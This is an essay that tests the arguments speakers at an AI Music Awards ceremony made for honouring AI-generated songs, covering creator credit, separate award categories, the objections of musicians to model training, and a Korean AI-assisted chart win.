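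The same AI tool can help one musician and reduce another's work. A songwriter who generates a gospel choir for a demo can finish it that evening and pitch it to a label the next day. Four singers lose a session if she would otherwise have hired them, but if she would have sent the demo without a choir, they lose nothing and may get a booking if the label wants to record the song properly.

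## The arguments for recognition, tested

Even if AI songs didn't take work from anyone, their creators would still have to show that the songs deserve prizes. Speakers at the AI Music Awards tried to do this, but each had only a sentence or two on a stage or a red carpet, so their arguments skip steps. The table fills in the missing steps as charitably as possible.

| Speaker | Premises | Conclusion |
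|---|---|---|
| Drake Murphy, a music producer | People call AI songs fake. A real person is behind each one. | AI songs aren't fake. |
| J. Frequency, a nominee | Hard work deserves respect. Making AI songs is harder than people think. | AI songs and their creators deserve respect. |
| The hosts, GioVanni Watson and Lana Hout | Critics said earlier tools didn't make real music, and they were wrong. Critics now say the same about AI. | The critics are probably wrong again. |
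| Several nominees | People with stories should be able to tell them in music. AI supplies the skills they lack. | We should welcome AI songs. |
| Romel Murphy, Xania Monet's radio promoter | Fans should decide what they hear. A radio company pulled Monet although fans were listening. | The company was wrong. |
| Eric Bellinger, a songwriter | Making music had no rules before AI. AI is no reason to start. | Nobody should make special rules for AI songs. |

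These arguments could support saying that an AI song can be art, crediting a particular person for it, or giving AI songs their own category. The first is fairly easy to justify, since a good poem doesn't stop being art when software sets it to music, but the other two are harder.

### The person behind the song

Richwine and Ross report that Drake Murphy, while presenting the award for best AI hip-hop song, said, "In a world where everybody calls AI fake, the human behind it is real." The award went to Slime Dot, whose creator is anonymous. DJ Shawn Q made a similar point about his winning collaboration with J. Frequency. Lawrence quotes him calling it a chance "to prove to you that we are not robots".

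Drake Murphy is right that there is a real person behind the music, but that is just as true when someone types one line and publishes the first result. Whether someone deserves credit depends on what they did, which isn't part of Murphy's argument.

Greg Kennelty, who writes the newsletter Mostly Yelling, attacked AI music in *I Can't Respect AI-Generated Music or Its Creators* (Kennelty, 2026), less than three weeks before the ceremony. He wants musicians to be able to explain, in an interview or in writing, why a song sounds the way it does. Slime Dot's creator could write such an account anonymously, but the anonymity would make it hard for outsiders to check.

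The best reply is that audiences have often admired anonymous artists. Readers enjoy Elena Ferrante's novels without knowing who she is. But they can assume that she wrote the sentences, while Slime Dot's listeners can't assume the same of the rapping or the beat. SIQA could ask the creator for evidence in private and publish only a description of the work, which would protect the creator's identity and still tell listeners what the prize was for.

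Being artificial is also a theme of Slime Dot's songs. Viply notes that one song is called "No Soul" and that the line "Nothing is real" recurs. That is a good reason to take the songs seriously as art, even though it is unclear whom to credit for them.

### Lyricists, producers and directors

Many people in the arts get credit for work that depends on someone else's performance. Bernie Taupin has spent most of his career writing lyrics that Elton John sets to music and sings. Taupin shares the songwriting credit, but nobody credits him with the singing. Telisha Jones describes working in much the same way, with Suno in John's place. This comparison supports a prize for her lyrics, but it gives much less support to the prize for AI artist of the year, because most people would take an artist prize to cover the voice as well.

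A record producer is a better comparison for people who shape the music. A producer might ask the singer to hold back in the second verse, listen to the new take, and ask for another. Someone who regenerates that verse, replaces the drums and mixes the stems works similarly, and SIQA's producer award suits that work, but someone who keeps asking for a whole new song is closer to a talent scout at an audition.

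The most flattering comparison is with a film director, who often gets the main credit for a film without acting in it or operating the camera, because the director's decisions affect every shot. A creator who makes decisions about every section of a song could reasonably claim similar credit. But a film also credits its cast, editor and composer, who can win awards of their own. In a fully generated song, nobody fills those roles. The nearest candidates are the musicians in the training data, and no credit list could identify which of them contributed to a particular line. The creator therefore deserves credit for directing the software, but nobody should be credited with the singing.

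### Hard work and creative direction

J. Frequency told Reuters that "a lot of things we do behind the scenes is hard work", and that art is art and AI music is just another expression of it. The South Korean production duo Glorywave has since said something similar about its AI song "The Adult I Dreamed Of". 三立新聞網's *改寫KPOP歷史！AI歌手奪人氣歌謠冠軍* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the duo generated the melody and vocals and then did a lot of post-production.

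Kennelty isn't impressed by this kind of work. He compares prompting to ordering a pizza online, which doesn't make the customer a chef, and says that repeated prompting is only editing. He also notes that uploads of fully AI-generated tracks to Deezer have grown quickly from about 10,000 a day in January 2025, and infers that the tracks take little effort to make. The figures suggest that many AI songs are easy to make, but they don't measure how hard J. Frequency works.

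The pizza comparison fits people who publish the first result. It fits less well if the customer writes the recipe and sends the sauce back thirty times with instructions. At some point that customer is designing the dish, even though someone else cooks it. Editing can be creative, and film editors have their own Oscar, but Kennelty is right that an editor's credit differs from an author's.

The hours spent on a song are a poor measure of its artistic merit. Paul McCartney has said that the tune of "Yesterday" came to him in a dream, and plenty of people have spent months on dull songs. Effort alone doesn't earn copyright protection in the US either. Hard work matters mainly as a sign that someone made many choices, so judges could assess those choices directly.

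Shamielle Alston, founder of the Academy of Emerging Music Arts & Sciences, proposed this a month before the ceremony in Hypebot's *What Should Music Awards Recognize in the Age of AI?* (2026). She wants awards to recognise human creative direction. Her questions for judges include:

- Where did the concept originate?
- Who made the meaningful creative decisions, and who revised the work?
- Who shaped the emotional intention?
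- Who decided what belonged in the song and what didn't?
- Who can explain why the finished work sounds the way it does?

Alston argues that as generators get better, judges can learn less from a polished recording about what its maker contributed. I think her proposal is the best so far, because it distinguishes a person who rewrites lyrics and rejects dozens of versions from one who presses a button once. A jury that judged only the finished sound might prefer the second person's song.

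Alston's last question is the weakest. Some good singers can't explain what they do, and a chatbot can write a fluent account of decisions nobody made. To check an answer, judges would need drafts, early versions and the generator's prompt history. Some creators would refuse to share these, as Jason Allen did with the prompts for his prizewinning picture. Careful direction also doesn't guarantee a good song. Judges could use her questions to decide who should get credit, then judge the song by listening to it.

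Other prizes use blunter tests. The Music+Sound Awards, for music and sound in advertising, film and games, accept AI tools only if "removing any AI tools used would not fundamentally alter the creative identity" of the work. A Monet song would fail, because without Suno only a poem would remain. The test is easy to understand, but it measures how much a work depends on a tool, which isn't quite the same as how little a person contributed. *Switched-On Bach* wouldn't be the same album without its synthesizer, but Wendy Carlos plainly did the work.

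The Production Music Awards remove any track found to contain AI-generated audio or musical elements. Another music prize, HIMA, allows generated vocals and backing tracks in a supporting role under its *AI Protocol*, but requires people to give the main performances. Jones could make a case under Alston's proposal, but both sets of rules would exclude her.

Alston's proposal supports crediting people, but she doesn't use it to argue for a separate category. Her Ellison Awards include human-directed AI music alongside music made in traditional ways. She says it would miss the point if people came to know them simply as "AI music awards".

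### What critics said about older tools

The hosts opened the show by saying that whenever "the synthesizer, the drum machine, Auto-Tune" changed the sound of music, "somebody said it wasn't real music". They then honoured "the human artists whose voice, taste, and soul are all over this work".

One problem is that they listed only tools that became accepted. Critics of something new in music are sometimes right. In 1990 the pop duo Milli Vanilli won the Grammy for best new artist, and the Recording Academy took it back later that year after their producer admitted that other people had sung on the records. People who had called the duo fake were right about the credit, although the songs were still music. The AI Music Awards didn't deceive anyone in this way, since everyone knew the voices were generated. But the Milli Vanilli case shows that "it isn't real" can be a fair complaint about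 who deserves a prize.

Critics also deny that a song generator is just another musical tool. Kennelty jokes that he has been shouting at his guitar for riffs in the style of the metal band Cannibal Corpse, and it isn't doing anything. 虎嗅网's *AI音乐到底算不算垃圾？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on whether AI music is rubbish, argues that traditional tools help a musician finish a work, whereas generative AI compresses the whole of creation into a prompt.

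Glorywave, by contrast, describes AI as a "modern instrument", according to Tracy's *不用流汗也能拿1位？* (2026). Both descriptions can be accurate, because Suno's users can write notes in its editor or type a single sentence. Hypebot's *5 Insights From Berklee's AI Music Summit* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Moody, a music lawyer, told a conference in June that people often lump together production tools, song-generating software and voice cloning when they talk about AI in music. The hosts' comparison works for only some uses of AI.

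Even where the comparison works, it doesn't support a separate category. The three tools won acceptance when people stopped caring that a record used them, not through prizes of their own. If AI wins acceptance the same way, the best AI country song will compete for best country song, and there will be no need for the AI Music Awards.

Jones made a related prediction on the red carpet, saying that AI music is a new thing people "just have to get used to". She may be right that people will get used to it, as they did to canned laughter, but that wouldn't make the music good.

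### Stories without musical training

Many nominees said they had stories to tell but lacked some of the skills to set them to music. Rebel Redeemed 316, who won the rock award, said he began by writing songs about struggles, addiction and redemption. Ava Bently's creator, who had already lost her singing voice, said in an acceptance speech that exactly a year earlier she had been in intensive care after major heart surgery. Josua Waghubinger, who records as Butterbro, said in the 2025 announcement from the Fanvue World AI Creator Awards that AI lets artists release ideas that "might otherwise never leave their notebooks".

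Kennelty doesn't want a high barrier to making music. He is happy for anyone to buy a mixer and ten guitar pedals and make an awful noise. But he thinks people should care enough to do "a little homework" and learn how to do what they want to do.

This is reasonable to ask of a healthy person with free evenings and some money, but it doesn't help Ava Bently's creator, who made music from childhood and has damaged vocal cords that practice can't repair. Jones might have found a composer willing to set her poems to music, but she would have had to pay musicians before knowing whether anyone wanted to hear the songs. So the nominees have a strong argument for letting people use generators and release what they make.

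Their argument is much weaker as a claim to credit for the music. If the software supplied the skills a nominee lacked, the nominee can't take credit for them. The nominee can still take credit for the story, and usually the words, which can be the best part of a song. A prize for lyrics or storytelling would suit these nominees well.

The argument also doesn't justify a category based on the use of AI. Bellinger had already won a Grammy as a songwriter when his AI project won the Human + AI hybrid award, and Glorywave consists of two professional composers, so neither needed AI to be heard. Prizes meant to help newcomers usually define a category by experience. The Music+Sound Awards have Rising Star categories that cost £45 to enter at the early rate, compared with £190 for advertising. AI News' *AI Music's Global Stage* reports that judges of the Future Sound Awards, the earlier prize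 for AI songs, aimed to reward originality regardless of musical experience, but that contest still required everyone to use the same AI software.

### Fans and gatekeepers

Romel Murphy accused iHeartRadio of gatekeeping by dropping Monet. He told the audience this was "not cool", Lawrence reports.

Choosing songs is a radio station's job, and every station turns down far more music than it plays. Fans could still hear Monet on streaming services. A more serious problem is that listeners can't decide whether they want AI songs if they don't know which songs are AI, and most people do badly at identifying them in listening tests. Murphy's argument is strongest for a clearly labeled song, because a station that drops it is then overruling people who knew it was AI when they chose it.

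Only creators in SIQA's register could vote, so fans didn't decide the awards either. Lawrence observes that the artist at the top of the ballot had also topped the charts, though the voters could have chosen someone else.

South Korea soon provided a better test. On 13 November, the day of the Los Angeles ceremony, "The Adult I Dreamed Of" became the first AI-assisted song to top the main chart on Melon, the country's largest music streaming service. Glorywave had released it in June under the name MEOMURU. The duo wrote the lyrics and used Suno for the melody, arrangement and vocals (Pyo, 2026, *AI-voiced song beats TXT, ILLIT to top local music show, reigniting debate*). The song, a rock ballad about failing to become the adult you once imagined, spread as background music for short videos.

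On 29 November the song won *Inkigayo*, a weekly television show that ranks songs by streaming, sales, social media, votes and airplay. It scored 4,997 points, against 4,834 for the girl group ILLIT and 4,720 for the boy band TXT. Digital music supplied 4,883 of its points, more than ILLIT's total. The song got nothing for album sales, social media or live voting, and one point from viewers who voted before the show. TXT, by contrast, got 2,000 points for social media and only 1,041 for digital music, according to Tracy.

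People clearly listened to the song, but almost nobody voted for it. Its streams are much better evidence of popularity than a few thousand paid downloads on an American sales chart. The low vote may reflect K-pop's organised fan clubs more than dislike of AI, since an act with no singer has few devoted fans to mobilise. Still, it suggests that people can enjoy a song without caring whether its maker wins anything. There was no singer to collect the trophy, and the show ended without the usual speech and encore.

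After an AI singer won on a music show, the singer Kim Jae-joong, formerly of TVXQ, wrote that he felt sorry for artists who had worked hard on their music. In The Korea Daily's *Kim Jae-joong — AI Singer's Music Show Win Sparks Debate* (2026), he also asked whether an AI robot that advanced science should win a Nobel Prize, and argued that acknowledging AI's achievements is separate from giving it human status. He called the singers on stage that night the real winners.

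Kim's distinction is sound, but it doesn't count against Glorywave, because nobody proposed giving Suno rights or an award. The Nobel comparison is a bigger problem for the creators than for their critics. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, the model they built to predict protein structures. Biologists who later used it to find the shape of a particular protein didn't share the prize. By that standard, some of the credit for a generated melody might go to Suno's engineers.

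The producers of *Inkigayo* replied on 1 December that they couldn't selectively exclude songs that Korean music platforms had officially released, but would consider "reasonable standards" (MLim, 2026, *"Inkigayo" Responds To Controversy Over AI Project MEOMURU's Win*). They have few existing standards to draw on. In August, Pyo writes, the Korea Music Copyright Association set out how it would recognise people's share in songs made with AI, but it later dropped those standards, saying there had been too little public debate. The National Assembly held two forums on the subject, and neither produced specific criteria.

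The argument that listeners should decide is a good one for allowing AI songs onto charts that measure listening. It doesn't establish who made a song, and it doesn't support giving AI songs a chart of their own.

### Whether music ever had rules

When Bellinger accepted the award for "Influence", he said he didn't think "there were any rules when it came to making music" before AI, and that rules shouldn't start now.

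Taken literally, this is false. Producers need permission to sample a record, and filmmakers need permission to use a song. Bellinger's own prize depended on a rule that reserves SIQA's hybrid class for artists who clone their own voice.

He probably meant that nobody gets to say how an artist may make a song. That is a respectable view, and it supports counting AI songs as art, since musicians have long made records out of tape loops and traffic noise. But a prize has to have rules. Requiring singing for a singing award doesn't restrict how people make music, just as banning bicycles from a marathon doesn't stop people from cycling elsewhere.

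Bellinger could fairly reply that organisers shouldn't invent a rule just to keep one kind of artist out. Requiring the winner of a vocal prize to have sung meets that standard, because the prize is for singing. But if a person wrote every word of an AI song, organisers would need a reason beyond the purpose of the prize to ban it from a lyrics award.

### A tool or a genre

According to Reuters, presenters and winners argued that AI music belongs to a new genre, while many nominees called AI a tool that helped bring their songs to life. These claims are in tension. If Suno is only a tool, Monet's songs are R&B and should compete with other R&B. Putting them in a different genre just because they were made with AI implies that the software contributes something important to the result.

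The prizes support the first view, because SIQA divided them by existing genre. Its organisers therefore expected voters to compare a country song with other country songs. Listeners seem to care about the older genres too. Lawrence reports that gospel made up 8.7% of the songs creators submitted to SIQA's charts early in 2026 but 21.2% of the places on them. Someone who enjoys Sheena Taylor's "I Denounce You Satan" probably listens to more gospel than AI hip-hop.

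A tool can lead to a genre, as the synthesizer led to synth-pop, so the two claims aren't strictly contradictory. But then the genre would include only songs that do something distinctive with AI, and most of the winners wouldn't obviously qualify. Viply finds Monet's sound smooth and not very original, and asks whether this is a new art form or mainly a clever business model. It could be both, as Motown was, but an original sound would strengthen the case that it's a new art form.

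The artists show some signs of shared habits that could grow into something more. Slime Dot writes about being unreal. Lawrence saw Olivia B Moore's spoken performance as a model for artists who don't want to be "cosplaying" as their AI personas. These ideas about identity and performance could apply equally to country or rap, so "scene" seems a better word than "genre" for the people who met at The Mayan. They know each other's work, face the same hostility and have begun to develop their own ways of appearing on stage.

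### Musicians who object to the training

Some musicians object to how the generators were made, whatever the songs are like. More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in February 2025 to protest AI training on their work, according to The Daily Dot's *New competition, Future Sound Awards*. Students at Berklee College of Music in Boston protested outside the college's AI music summit in June 2026. One of them, Theo Wheeler, said people at the top of the AI music industry were "deciding it for the rest of us".

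The objection extends easily to the awards, although neither protest was about them. Suno trained its earlier models on recordings without permission. Prizes for songs made with those models advertise the product and make the copying seem normal. So nobody should give such prizes until the musicians have agreed and been paid.

This is a serious argument against honouring the songs, because a prize is a public endorsement and an organiser can decline to give one. It doesn't show that the songs aren't art, just as a statue is still a statue if the sculptor's supplier stole the marble. Creators can reply that they copied nobody's recordings themselves and that the courts haven't settled whether the training was lawful. They can also point out that rap won its first Grammy before a court had ruled on sampling. But rap didn't depend on samplers in the way that every Monet recording depends on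 a generator.

An organiser could meet the objection by accepting only songs from licensed generators. ElevenLabs, for example, advertises that its music model uses only recordings it has permission for. Early in 2026, this rule would have excluded most of the songs submitted to SIQA's charts, because creators made them with Suno, and the models Suno describes as licensed were still months away. A milder step would be to publish the generator and version used for every nominated song, so that voters could decide how much the training matters. SIQA already requires creators to disclose their tools when they submit songs to its charts.

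Licensing would satisfy only some of the objectors. A session player may still object if a label licensed her recordings without asking or paying her. Kennelty calls the output theft, but he also thinks prompting isn't a skill, and no licence would change his mind about that. The Chinese commentary is just as cynical about the record companies, and says they oppose new technology only when they can't yet charge for it.

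### What a separate category would do

Rebel Redeemed 316 and many Korean fans both want a separate chart for AI songs, but for opposite reasons. Rebel Redeemed 316 thanked SIQA "for what you're doing to legitimize this space", while the Korean fans think it's unfair for AI songs to compete with human singers.

The effect of a separate chart for AI songs depends on whether they can also appear on the main charts. SIQA's charts and prizes allow this, so Monet can appear on them and on Billboard. They give AI songs recognition but don't protect human musicians. A compulsory separate chart would free places on the main charts for human singers and might keep some publicity for them. It wouldn't return any streams to them or change how a streaming service divides its royalties. It would also give AI songs some legitimacy, because ranking them every week treats them as music worth ranking.

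K-pop recently had a similar argument over a category unrelated to AI. The Grammys created an award for Asian pop, and BTS declined to submit their music because they wanted to compete for general prizes such as album of the year. *K-Pop Star Slams AI-Generated Songs Being Rewarded at Awards Shows* (Catlin, 2026) reports that some of Korea's biggest agencies took the same position in solidarity. Harvey Mason Jr. of the Recording Academy replied that more categories mean recognition for more artists.

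Both sides have a point. A star like BTS has little to gain from a special prize and may worry that voters will think the group belongs only in that category. An unknown creator gains a stage, an audience and an award to use in publicity. Most AI artists are in the unknown creator's position today, but Monet may not be for long.

Creators can ask for their own prize and still compete on ordinary charts without contradicting themselves. In 2011, *Toy Story 3* won the Oscar for best animated feature and was also nominated for best picture. Animation is a better model for AI music than a genre is, because it is a method used for both comedies and war stories. But Oscar voters could see that *Toy Story 3* was animated, while listeners may not know that a song was made with AI unless its creator discloses it.

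Calling AI music a new genre weakens Romel Murphy's complaint, which depends on Monet's songs being R&B. An R&B station that refuses to play jazz isn't gatekeeping, because jazz is a different genre. If AI music is also a different genre, iHeartRadio had an ordinary reason to leave Monet off its R&B stations.
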